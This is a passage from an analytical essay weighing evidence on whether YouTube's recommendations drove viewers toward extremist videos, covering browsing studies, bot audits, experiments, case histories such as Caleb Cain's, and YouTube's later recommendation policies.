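People's browsing outside YouTube also suggests that their own tastes shaped what they watched. When someone went straight from a news site to a right-wing or far-right video, the site was right-wing or far-right about half the time. Members of the far-right group were three times as likely as an average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, and members of the anti-woke group were 2.2 times as likely.

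Finally, the team checked whether viewing became more extreme the longer a person stayed. In sittings of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly from beginning to end, with slightly more near the start. Longer sittings contained a smaller share of political video of every kind. This is good evidence against the idea that people move from debates to white nationalist lectures within a single sitting. It is weak evidence about slower changes, because 80 percent of sittings consisted of a single video, and the test would miss a person who moved from talk shows to extremists over a year of short visits.

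Haroon and colleagues object that browsing histories can't separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's own choices. The objection holds for the Nielsen records, which contain the videos people played but not the ones YouTube offered them.

### A few heavy viewers in 2020

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded both what people watched on YouTube and what it recommended to them. They recruited 1,181 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension between July and December 2020. Whenever a participant opened a YouTube video, the extension saved a copy of the page, including the suggestions beside the video and the button showing whether the participant subscribed to the channel. The team recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or had earlier expressed resentment of women or Black Americans, then weighted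 the results to resemble the adult population.

Over those months, 15 percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6 percent watched at least one from an extremist channel. Extremist channels received about 0.5 percent of all views. Only 1.7 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist ones.

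The 0.6 percent is about seven people in a sample of 1,181. Its confidence interval runs from zero to 4.6 percent, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the general finding that a few people did most of the viewing matches what Hosseinmardi and colleagues found. Half of the heaviest viewers of alternative channels spent more than 29 hours a week on YouTube in total, compared with a median of about 12 minutes for all participants. Joe Rogan accounted for 22 percent of the time spent on alternative channels, so the figures for those channels partly describe the audience of one very popular podcast.

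Most of the viewing came from subscribers. People who subscribed to the channel they were watching accounted for 61 percent of views of alternative channels and 55 percent of views of extremist ones. Including people who subscribed to another channel of the same type raises the figures to 93 and 85 percent. Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), the university's announcement of the study, mistakenly presents these as percentages of viewers. Only 39 percent of the people who watched an alternative channel ever watched one they subscribed to, and the many casual visitors contributed few views.

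About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, compared with 42 percent for mainstream news videos. Nine percent of views of extremist videos followed a visit to a site such as Gab, Parler or 4chan, even though these sites have few users.

### How often recommendations led people there

Chen and colleagues defined a rabbit hole by four conditions and counted how many visits to videos were left as they added each one.

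| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Counting only the cases that ended at an extremist channel leaves 0.002 percent of visits and 1 percent of participants.

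These percentages are low partly because most people were watching something unrelated to politics, where YouTube almost never suggested such channels. Premise 4 is about people who were already watching alternative channels. Beside those videos, 48 percent of recommendations were for alternative channels and 50.3 percent were for either alternative or extremist ones, leaving about 2.4 percent for extremist channels. At 18 recommendations a page, that is roughly one extremist suggestion for every two or three alternative videos opened. A few heavy viewers dominate this average, and some of them already subscribed to extremist channels, so a casual fan of Rogan would probably have seen far fewer. But the rate is well above zero, and a curious viewer would soon have come across an extremist suggestion.

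The participants who watched these channels had usually scored higher for hostile sexism beforehand. The researchers had answers from 851 participants to questions about sexism and race from late 2018. Their model predicts that someone with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and someone with the highest score for 383 minutes, with a wide prediction interval of 76 to 1,933. For extremist channels, the prediction rises from a few seconds to 51 minutes. Racial resentment made no clear difference once the model accounted for sexism, but the two attitudes were so closely correlated in this sample that separating them may not be possible.

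Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, told Dartmouth that they interpret the link as a sign that "people are seeking this content out". That's the most natural reading, but the survey took place almost seven years after YouTube began ranking by watch time, so some participants could already have acquired these attitudes on YouTube.

The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, published an earlier report from the same project that gave a very different impression. The report found that 9.2 percent of participants had watched an extremist channel and 22.1 percent an alternative one, and called exposure to extremist videos "disturbingly common". A member of Congress cited it at a hearing with Google's chief executive in March 2021. The later estimates are lower, but the tone changed at least as much because of what the writers chose to emphasise.

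### Bots that copy a real viewer

The experiment that Hosseinmardi and a partly different team published in 2024 comes closest to a direct test of the recommender's causal effect. The team copied real people's viewing histories to create pairs of identical simulated viewers. One of each pair then began following recommendations, while the other carried on as before.

The researchers began with Nielsen records from October 2021 to December 2022 and took runs of 120 consecutive videos that real people had watched. They chose 125 of these histories. Thirty-two came from people who watched almost entirely centrist channels, and 93 came from people with light, medium or heavy far-right viewing. For each history, they set up four bots with their own Google accounts. All four watched the person's first 60 videos in order, which gave YouTube the same information about each. Then they separated:

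- One bot, the control, went on to the 60 videos that the person had really watched next.
- One always played the first suggestion beside the current video.
- One picked at random from the top 30 suggestions beside the video.
- One picked at random from the top 15 videos on the home page.

The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories, because YouTube does not give identical accounts identical recommendations. They then scored each video by the politics of its channel, on a scale where zero is the average and the standard deviation is 0.08, and subtracted:

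$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{recommender only}}.$$

If the result is positive, the real person watched material further to the right than the recommender would have chosen alone.

For centrist viewers, the four bots differed little, with an effect size below 0.2, so following recommendations did not lead a moderate viewer towards partisan channels. For far-right viewers, all three bots that followed recommendations moved towards the centre while the control did not, and their gap from the control was widest for the heaviest viewers. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points, so a history with 30 such videos would add 0.06 to 0.09 points, or about one standard deviation. The home page was the most moderate source of videos, and the first suggestion was more moderate than the rest of the list. The recommended videos did not become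 more extreme as the bots kept watching.

The result held when the team used far-left viewers instead, and when the 17 heaviest far-right accounts subscribed to their three favourite channels. In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist person had watched. Far-right suggestions largely disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90.

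This is strong evidence against one version of the rabbit hole, in which a person lets YouTube choose and ends up among extremists. But it doesn't measure how much recommendations added, because the control bot copied the viewing of a real person who had used YouTube with recommendations. Suppose every list of 30 suggestions contains one far-right video, and a viewer always clicks on it. The control bot would watch 60 far-right videos, while the bot that picks at random would watch about two. Under the experiment's method, the gap would count as the viewer's preference and the recommender would appear to have a moderating effect, even though the viewer had found all 60 videos through recommendations.

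So the experiment compares a viewer choosing from YouTube's suggestions with nobody choosing. It also fixes the number of videos at 60, so, like the last column in Lee's table, it measures how extreme the average video is and can't detect whether recommendations increase the total watched.

The bots also watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, so that months of viewing would fit into a few days. The researchers doubt that this changed the recommendations much. It might have if the ranker learns from watch time, because a three-hour broadcast that a devoted fan watched to the end would count as only ten minutes of viewing. YouTube might have suggested more far-right videos if the bots had watched for longer.

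Using a different method, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* that YouTube users are in mild ideological echo chambers, mainly because of their own behaviour.

### The amplification paradox

Some audits find that following recommendations leads to more partisan or fringe material, but browsing records suggest that little of the audience for such material comes from recommendations. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this the amplification paradox. They attribute it to audits following recommendations that real viewers would not click.

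The researchers simulated this with 600 users, 600 items and five political topics. Each user valued the items according to their own politics, and the far-left and far-right items appealed to the fewest people. A simple recommender suggested items that similar users had chosen. When new users clicked at random, extreme items became more common in their recommendations wherever they had started. For users who began with one far-right item, the far-right share rose from about 13 to 17 percent in 20 steps. When users chose according to taste, they never picked extreme items more often than they would have from the whole catalogue, and by that baseline the recommender reduced extreme viewing.

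The model represents only how many people like each topic, not how extreme the topic is, so random clicks would lead to Japanese carpentry in the same way. The explanation is attractive because it doesn't require the software to favor outrage or the audience to especially want it.

It's still only a possible explanation. The researchers ran the model with one set of parameters and acknowledge that it is far simpler than YouTube. They compare it to an existence proof, because they needed to show only that some reasonable model produces both findings. That answers the objection that the model is too simple, but not the more important objection that its simulated users' tastes never change. Critics such as Tufekci fear that people acquire a taste for extreme videos by watching them, and a model with fixed tastes can't show whether this happens.

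### Whether this clears the recommender

The researchers don't claim that these studies clear YouTube of blame, though many readers took them that way. Nyhan told Dartmouth that YouTube was still hosting extremist videos for free and "funneling" them to subscribers. In *What big data reveals about online extremism* (2021), Hosseinmardi said, "I can't claim that there's no fault for any platform", though she thought society had to examine itself as well. Tiffany (2023) was also more careful than those readers. Her Atlantic article, *Very, Very Few People Are Falling Down the YouTube Rabbit Hole*, said that YouTube's crackdown seemed to have worked, but that the world would never know what had been happening before it.

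The most serious objection is that recommendations may have led people to subscribe in the first place. Suppose that in 2017 YouTube recommended an interview with a white nationalist to someone who had never heard of him. The viewer liked it, subscribed, and had watched 300 of his videos by the end of 2020. A browser extension installed that July would record a loyal subscriber who hardly needed recommendations. But compared with a YouTube that had never recommended the interview, all 300 views might count as amplification. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also notes that the 2020 data leave open whether recommendations first introduced people to these channels.

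Chen and colleagues accept that people susceptible to such videos may have found them before 2019, which would leave fewer newcomers for a 2020 study to detect. This is one reason they describe their count of rabbit holes as a lower bound. The test using bots that subscribed to three channels doesn't address this problem, because it measured what happens after someone subscribes. A better test would follow a large group of people from before their first subscription to an extreme channel and record what brought them to it.

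The records from 2016 to 2019 help a little, because three of those four years came before YouTube's changes. Tiffany's remark is therefore truer of what YouTube recommended than of what people watched. If recommendations had been bringing in many new far-right viewers before 2019, the group should have grown, but it shrank slightly after 2016. Recommendations could still have been bringing in new viewers while old ones left. The records also begin nearly four years after the switch to watch time, so people who found extreme channels between 2012 and 2015 would already have been regular viewers when the records began. Hosseinmardi's team says that rerunning its experiment on the old YouTube would require rebuilding the site as it was, which the team considers impossible.

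All these studies also leave out phones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that about 40 percent of people in a separate mobile panel used YouTube at least once a month, compared with 20 percent in the desktop panel, but they could not see what the mobile users watched. Nobody knows which way this omission biases the results, because people may rely on recommendations more on a phone, where typing is a nuisance, or they may mostly open links that friends send them.

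In the 2020 sample, 1 percent of people followed a recommendation to an extremist channel of a kind they didn't subscribe to. If the same share of American adults did so, that would still be about 2.6 million people in five months, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 4.6 million. Most of them can't have watched for long. Among people who watched any extremist video, those who subscribed to no such channel averaged 0.04 minutes a week, or less than a minute over the whole study. But anyone who stayed and subscribed would have counted as a subscriber from then on, so this average would leave out what they watched afterward.

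## Whether watching changed what people believed

Premise 6 is that watching changed what people believed. The heaviest viewers of extreme channels in 2020 had usually expressed hostile views of women two years earlier, so some of them were probably looking for hosts who already agreed with them. *Selection* means that people seek out what they already believe. *Reinforcement* means that viewing strengthens an existing belief or keeps it from fading. *Conversion* means that viewing leads someone to a new belief.

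Suppose five people watch the same white nationalist's channel all year. The table gives their agreement with him on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Viewer | January | December, after watching | December, without watching | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 8 | Selection |
| Ben | 6 | 8 | 6 | Reinforcement |
| Cara | 8 | 8 | 5 | Reinforcement |
| Dev | 1 | 8 | 1 | Conversion |
| Eli | 1 | 8 | 8 | Another cause, such as friends |

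All five people would report identical views in a December survey. Adding a January survey would distinguish Dev from Ana, but Cara would still look like Ana, and Eli would still look like Dev. To tell those pairs apart, researchers would need the fourth column, which nobody can observe for an individual. They can estimate it for groups by choosing at random who watches what. If they can't do that, they can check whether the belief or the viewing came first, although something else may have caused both.

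### Caleb Cain's viewing history

Kevin Roose's *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (The New York Times, 2019) is the best-known account of conversion by YouTube. Its subject, Caleb Cain, was 26 when it was published. He had dropped out of community college in West Virginia and considered himself a liberal. In late 2014, when he was broke and depressed, YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux. Molyneux talked about his difficult childhood, gave advice on dating and job interviews, and argued against feminism. Cain found him fascinating even when he disagreed.

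Over the next two years, Cain moved on to Steven Crowder, Paul Joseph Watson and Lauren Southern, a far-right Canadian activist. In 2016 he got a job packing boxes in a warehouse, where he could listen all day. He watched nearly 4,000 videos that year, more than twice as many as the year before. After the presidential election he found openly white nationalist channels. He came to believe that Muslim immigrants threatened Western civilisation and that innate differences in IQ explained racial disparities, though he says he never accepted Holocaust denial or the idea of a white ethnostate.

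Cain gave Roose a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. It confirms much of the story, down to the Crowder livestream Cain put on at 1:41 a.m. on election night. But the log goes back only to 2015, so it can't confirm the recommendation that Cain says started it all. For that, Roose had to rely on Cain's memory more than four years later.

Molyneux was also moving to the right in these years. He talked more about race and invited white nationalists onto his show, so a loyal viewer could have reached more extreme material without changing channels. Cain's beliefs could therefore have changed partly because a host he trusted had changed, even if the recommender had stopped suggesting anything new.

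In 2018 Cain began getting recommendations for left-wing creators who made videos in the style of the right. He watched Southern debate immigration with Steven Bonnell (Destiny), hoping she would win, and reluctantly concluded that she had lost. He then watched Natalie Wynn, a former academic philosopher who runs the channel ContraPoints, and gradually came to share her views. Wynn and others like her covered the same subjects as far-right creators so that YouTube would recommend their videos to the same people. By 2019 Cain was running a left-wing channel of his own.

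Cain's story fits conversion better than selection, and he seems to have been converted twice. Anyone who blames YouTube's recommendations for the first change should also give them some credit for the second. Still, Cain may have been easier to persuade than the phrase "liberal college dropout" suggests, since his conservative Christian grandparents had raised him and he had browsed the message board 4chan as a teenager. We can't tell from a viewing log whether he would have come to similar views through 4chan.

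The New York Times also cites Bellingcat, an investigative news site, which analysed messages from far-right chat rooms. When members explained what had converted them, they named YouTube more often than anything else. But everyone in those chat rooms had already joined the far right, and people who watched Molyneux and lost interest had no reason to be there. Molyneux had more than 900,000 subscribers in 2019. Whether he had converted half of them or one in a thousand, a reporter could have found someone like Cain. Cain's case is decent evidence that YouTube can help to convert a person, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

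### The Christchurch attacker

On March 15, 2019, an Australian white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack interviewed him and reported in 2020 that, by his own account, he seldom commented on far-right sites and found YouTube "a far more significant source of information and inspiration". The commissioners knew he had visited 4chan and 8chan, a similar board, but considered his account consistent with the evidence they had seen, which pointed to "more substantial use of YouTube". He had also donated $138.89 to Molyneux's podcast and channel, according to Newshub's *Christchurch terror attack gunman donated to far-right YouTuber Stefan Molyneux* (2020).

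The commissioners wrote only that the evidence fitted what the attacker told them, and he was an unreliable witness with an interest in how people saw him. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, went further and wrote that the report made clear YouTube had "played a central role in motivating the shooter". The attacker had removed the hard drive from his computer, and investigators never found it. The commissioners did learn that he had shared YouTube links on Facebook and in a gaming chat room, many of which had since disappeared. His use of 4chan was much easier to miss because posts there are anonymous.

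Researchers at the University of Auckland later searched for the Christchurch terrorist's anonymous 4chan posts by matching the times and locations of posts with his travels, and by checking for personal details and his habitual grammatical errors. In The Conversation's *Christchurch terrorist discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out*, they report that he was calling for mass violence by 2015 and describe the 4chan community as "crucial" in his radicalisation. Two of the researchers, Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski, who have since published a book on the case, attribute more than 400 posts to him, according to 1News' *Chch mosque attack inquiry asked the wrong question, researchers say* (2026). Wilson says these posts contradict the terrorist's claim that he did not use extreme right-wing sites.

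The commissioners recorded a narrower claim, that he did not often comment on such sites. Four hundred posts in four years is about two a week, which he might have called infrequent. The posts also don't show that YouTube was unimportant to him, because someone can post twice a week on 4chan and watch YouTube every night. But they remove much of the reason to believe that YouTube mattered more, because that comparison relied on his word and on an incomplete record.

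The Christchurch gunman's case is better described as reinforcement than conversion. RNZ's *Christchurch gunman's racist views traced to when he was 12* (2020) reports that he expressed racist views from a young age, long before the period in question. Even without converting him, YouTube could have helped to turn a racist into a terrorist. The New Zealand coroner's *Decision of Coroner B Windley as to Scope of Issues for Inquiry* (2022) lists among the questions to investigate whether his online activity "can be shown" to have played a material role in his radicalisation, particularly between 2014 and 2017.

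Neither the attacker's statement nor the commissioners' finding on YouTube is about recommendations. Videos can inspire a person who searched for them or got them from friends.

### Experiments on a copy of YouTube

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos, and controlled its recommendations. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments between 2021 and 2024, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

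In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the issue and came back a week later to watch up to five videos. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. Half the participants always got a balanced set, with two videos from each side. The other half got a slanted set, in which three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched. Participants had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video before they could skip it, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. The researchers surveyed them again immediately afterwards.

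The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and, for some moderates, how long they stayed on the site. They raised the liberal share of the videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. In one experiment, they kept moderates who had started with a liberal video on the site for 7.3 minutes longer. In another, they made moderates who had started with a conservative video leave 4.9 minutes sooner.

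Slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions. The researchers scored attitudes from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative, and in most groups they found no detectable difference between the effects of slanted and balanced recommendations. The two exceptions came from the same experiment on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one step in the conservative direction on every five-point question.

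These are careful experiments, but the difference between the two sets of recommendations was small. After the first video, a participant chose at most four more, so a change of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to a quarter to a half of one video. Half a video about the minimum wage is unlikely to transform anyone's politics. The results are good evidence that making recommendations moderately more one-sided has little immediate effect, but we can't learn much from them about a viewer who changes everything they watch, as Cain did.

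Comparing moderates by their first video gave a stronger contrast, because the researchers randomly assigned them to start with a liberal or a conservative one. When slanted recommendations followed, those who started with a conservative video finished slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. Balanced recommendations produced no clear difference. The difference under slanted recommendations is the best experimental support for premise 6, since it suggests that a run of videos from one side can persuade people a little. It also shows that the surveys could detect persuasion when it occurred.

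The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea directly by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos, as autoplay might, that either became steadily more extreme or stayed about the same. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on participants' attitudes, though moderates' attitudes again differed slightly depending on whether they watched liberal or conservative videos. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had learned something new.

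"Extreme" here means extreme for a video about the minimum wage. Naijia Liu and colleagues considered subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, but decided that showing people videos about them would raise serious ethical problems, so no participant watched anything like Jared Taylor's channel. People may resist white nationalist videos more strongly than videos about wages, because most of them find the views repugnant. But they may also have fewer counterarguments ready, which could make them easier to persuade.

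The researchers say they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, effects on a small susceptible group, or effects of the recommender before YouTube changed it. They looked for larger effects by age, education, political interest and use of YouTube, and found none. They also checked the transcripts of videos that YouTube actually recommended and found that those recommended from extreme videos were slightly more moderate. YouTube officials had told Roose much the same in 2019 but declined to show him their data.

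### People who became more extreme in a year

An observational study can cover a longer period and the videos people chose for themselves. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2025), by Sarmad Chandio and Rishab Nithyanand, surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again in August 2022, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year between. Each participant answered questions about two of five issues (race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change). For each issue, they rated on a seven-point scale how far they would support illegal or violent action on behalf of their own beliefs.

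Each person's score was the larger of the two changes. The average score was a rise of 0.47 points, with a standard deviation of 0.98. The researchers classed people as "more extreme" if their score was more than one standard deviation above the average, a rise of over 1.45 points. This group had 158 people, and another 855 were classed as unchanged. After the researchers removed everyone with fewer than 50 recorded videos, 52 people remained in the "more extreme" group and 286 in the unchanged group.

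Over the year, the videos that the 52 watched contained 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more language of grievance than those the unchanged group watched, based on counts of words from standard lists in titles and transcripts. Among the 52, exposure to anger and grievance fell between the first and last quarters of the year, by 31 and 20 percent according to the paper's text, though its quarterly figures imply about 27 and 37 percent. In the unchanged group, exposure to anger rose by 11 percent. These changes don't fit well with the idea that angry videos make people more extreme, although angry videos early in the year may have had a delayed effect. It is at least as likely that people prone to supporting violence already preferred angrier videos.

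The way the researchers sorted people adds to the doubt. Someone whose score rose by 1.5 points on abortion and fell by 1.5 on climate change would count as more extreme, while someone whose score rose by 1.4 points on both would count as unchanged. The average change on each issue was between 0.06 and 0.13 points, so most of the average rise of 0.47 comes from taking the larger of two changes. Some of the 52 may simply have answered a little differently the second time.

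Chandio and Nithyanand's statistical tests also make the differences look more certain than they are. To stop the heaviest viewers from dominating, they picked a person at random and then one of that person's videos, thousands of times for each group. They then tested the draws as though each were a separate observation. But the draws came from only 52 people, and a few unusual people could account for a difference of 7 percent.

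Support for illegal or violent action is a sensible measure if the concern is terrorism, but a poor measure of conversion, because it shows how far people would go for their beliefs and not what those beliefs are. In June 2022, two months before the second survey, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Of the five issues, abortion had the largest average rise in support for such action. A lifelong supporter of abortion rights who became willing to back illegal protests would have counted as more extreme without changing sides or watching any extremist videos.

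The researchers then looked at the 34 channels that the 52 watched unusually heavily. Videos on these channels contained 39.8 percent more angry language than those on the comparison channels. But 70 percent of the heavily watched channels were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC, Fox and Ben Shapiro's show, compared with 34 percent of the comparison channels. The comparison channels included FailArmy, which posts clips of people's mishaps, and The Kelly Clarkson Show. Much of the gap may therefore come from the difference between news and entertainment, in a year when the news included Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

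### Whether producers or audiences moved first

The viewing histories also offered a way to examine Munger's idea that audiences shape what creators make. Chandio and Nithyanand used a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series help to predict another. Let $c_t$ be the amount of angry language in what a group watched on day $t$, and $p_t$ the amount in what its favoured channels published. The test fits

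$$c_t = a + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\, c_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k\, p_{t-k} + e_t$$

and asks whether the terms in $p$ improve the prediction. If they do, publishing "Granger-causes" viewing. Swapping $c$ and $p$ tests the other direction.

For the 52 people who became more extreme, publishing predicted viewing for three of six kinds of language: anger, power and talk about outsiders. Viewing predicted publishing only for anger, so that link ran both ways, with a lag of three days. In the unchanged group, publishing did not predict viewing for any of the six, but viewing predicted publishing for negative language and talk about outsiders. The researchers conclude that producers mostly lead viewers in the group that became more extreme, and that anger reinforces itself.

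The tests don't provide enough support for that conclusion. Six of the 24 were positive. About one would be positive by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, and the researchers raised that number by reporting whichever lag gave the strongest result. A news event could also produce the same pattern without either side influencing the other, if channels covered it on Monday and people caught up on Thursday. The conclusion also assumes that the viewing of 52 people represents that of a much larger audience, since CNN can't have been adjusting its programmes for those 52 alone. The researchers say that a Granger test can't establish causes.

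### Slow effects and rare ones

Cain watched thousands of videos over several years, and most people who watched the same hosts probably didn't become white nationalists. Critics of YouTube can therefore object that a 23-minute experiment would miss a change that is slow, rare or both.

Small effects could add up. Suppose one evening's viewing moves a person by 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1, far too little for any experiment to detect. If the whole effect lasts, 500 evenings will move them by 0.5. But if only 90 percent of the accumulated effect lasts from one evening to the next, the total never rises above $0.001/(1-0.9) = 0.01$. So the objection depends on how quickly persuasion wears off, which an experiment can't measure if it surveys people only immediately after they watch.

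Rare effects are even harder to rule out. Suppose one viewer in 1,000 moves by 0.5 and nobody else moves. The average shift would be 0.0005, a fortieth of the smallest effect that the experiments on the copy of YouTube could reliably detect. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers who warn that even low levels of amplification can do damage across YouTube's "vast user base", and puts the number of regular users in the United States at about 247 million. One in 1,000 of them would be 247,000 people.

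Defenders of YouTube can reply that this makes the accusation almost impossible to refute, because critics can always say that an effect not found after 23 minutes of viewing might take a month, or that one not found among 9,000 people might be confined to one in 10,000. Naijia Liu and colleagues point out that 23 minutes is already long for the field. The median exposure in the comparable experiments they reviewed was 101 seconds, and some of those experiments changed political attitudes.

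Both sides have a point because they are arguing about different claims. Tufekci wrote of YouTube radicalising billions of people. If that were true, ordinary participants' views should shift somewhat when their recommendations become more one-sided, and they mostly don't. The experiments don't rule out the claim that YouTube converts a small number of susceptible people, but they don't support it either, because they could not have detected such an effect. Anyone who makes this claim should say roughly how many people are affected, how far they move and how long it takes, so that others can test it.

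Naijia Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment by Haroon's group, which followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. When the researchers nudged the recommender towards balanced news, people watched more of it, but their attitudes didn't detectably change. This suggests that a longer experiment won't necessarily find an effect, although moving people towards balanced news may be different from moving them towards extremists. A large Facebook experiment with posts from like-minded sources also found no polarising effect, though some experiments on other platforms have found harmful effects.

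Detecting an average shift of 0.0005 would take about 1,600 times as many participants as detecting one of 0.02, because halving the shift quadruples the number needed. An experiment with about 2,700 participants would have to grow to more than four million. Academics already struggled to recruit a few thousand people for half an hour. YouTube could add a survey to its live tests of the recommender and ask people about their beliefs months later.

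## YouTube's later rules on recommendations and what they changed

Outside researchers can't experiment on YouTube's recommender, but YouTube has changed it several times since 2016, and each change offers a rough test of the earlier system. If people watched much less of a kind of video once YouTube stopped recommending it, then recommendations had been driving some of that viewing, as premise 5 requires. The test is less useful for the years of the billion-hour target, because the best independent measurements begin in October 2018, two years after YouTube reached the target.

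### Proposals that YouTube turned down

YouTube had long been able to keep a video on the site without recommending it. Micah Schaffer, who joined in 2006 to write its policies, said in Bloomberg's investigation in the Daily Herald that when videos praising anorexia became more common a few years later, moderators removed some, age-restricted others and stopped recommending others.

Before leaving Google in 2016, Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer, proposed a general rule that would add a third tier between allowed and forbidden videos, for those "close to the line" of YouTube's policies. Viewers could still find these videos, but YouTube would not recommend them. He argued that people acting in bad faith quickly learn what the rules are and stay just within them. The proposal reached the head of YouTube policy, and YouTube rejected it.

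In February 2018, a video calling victims of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" spread through YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page's recommendations to vetted news sources, but management rejected the proposal.

Bloomberg spoke to more than twenty current and recent employees and attributes the refusals to fear of losing engagement. That is plausible in a company that had spent four years pursuing watch time, but there is little evidence about particular decisions. Bloomberg doesn't say specifically why Zunger's idea was rejected, and its source for the trending-page decision did not know the reason. A former executive also described a legal motive for inaction. Lawyers advised employees who weren't moderators not to look for questionable videos, because knowing about them could weaken YouTube's protection from liability.

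YouTube disputed that it put engagement above everything else and that Wojcicki had neglected these problems. A spokeswoman said the company had spent the previous two years working on them, and pointed to more than 30 policy updates in 2018.

Google's leadership turned down another proposal because it might have made matters worse. After the 2016 election, many creators were unhappy about their pay, and YouTube's managers drew up a plan called Project Bean. YouTube would pool its income and divide it according to how many people watched each video and for how long, instead of paying channels for the advertisements on their own videos. This would have helped makers of sex education and music videos, which big advertisers avoided, but also long talk shows. If the formula had followed watch time alone, the talk show in the invented example of section 4 would have earned 12 times as much as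 the animator.

Engineers worked on Bean for at least a year. One person involved told Bloomberg that it would probably have made someone like Alex Jones, the founder of Infowars, one of YouTube's best-paid stars. Wojcicki presented the plan to Google's leaders in October 2017, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected it. Two people said he was partly worried that it would worsen filter bubbles, in which people see more and more of what they already believe. Another said the concern was that it would make payments too complicated. YouTube declined to comment.

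### Likes, surveys and "quality watch time"

YouTube started to change its ranking in late 2016, around the time it reached a billion hours a day. According to a spokeswoman, it added a measure of "social responsibility" based on shares, likes and dislikes. Since 2017 it has also used a metric called "responsibility", which includes answers to surveys shown after videos. YouTube said it received millions of answers a week but would not describe the metric fully.

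Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, report two more internal measures. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including on comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. In April 2019 YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate it.

Likes and surveys can identify videos that people finish and then regret watching. They work much less well for extremist videos, as Rebecca Lewis pointed out, because the people who watch them tend to like them. The five latest videos on Red Ice TV, a white nationalist channel, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Suppose YouTube shows such a video to 1,000 people, 40 watch it, and 36 of those say they enjoyed it. The satisfaction rate is 90 percent, and the 960 people who didn't watch never get a survey. A recommender that uses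 this signal could be even more likely to show the next video to the 36.

### Favouring established news sources

For news, YouTube decided to rely less on viewers' reactions. In 2017 it began to favour what it calls authoritative sources, such as CNN, Fox News and the Guardian, in search results and in the suggestions beside news videos. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019, explains that the quality of information matters "much more than engagement" for news, science and history. By then, 93 percent of the top ten results for searches like "Brexit" came from channels that YouTube rated highly.

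From June 2019, the company also planned to suggest more of these sources to people watching borderline videos. This probably explains much of the tendency to recommend large outlets that Ledwich and Zaitsev recorded that year. They were therefore auditing a recommender that YouTube had already changed to produce this kind of result.

### Limiting borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube said it would begin reducing recommendations of borderline content and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake cures for serious illnesses, claims that the Earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about events such as the September 11 attacks. This was close to what Zunger had proposed. The company expected the change to affect less than 1 percent of videos and to start with a small set in the United States.

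To find these videos, YouTube has outside evaluators rate a sample using public guidelines. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on medical claims. YouTube then trains models on the evaluators' consensus and uses them to check hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. People have to make the initial judgements because software has difficulty identifying intent. Reza Zadeh, whose company sells video-analysis software, told Bergen and Shaw that programs could find every video about the moon landing but could not immediately identify which ones denied it.

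The New Yorker's *The Fight for the Future of YouTube* notes that the guidelines let evaluators mark down hateful ideas even when a speaker expresses them in a "polite" or "academic-sounding" way. A soft-spoken white nationalist could therefore lose recommendations if the software learned to identify his videos.

The policy has two large exceptions. Borderline videos can still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's own subscribers. Because subscribers accounted for most views of alternative and extremist videos in 2020, the rule could prevent such channels from finding new viewers while hardly affecting their existing audiences.

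### Removals

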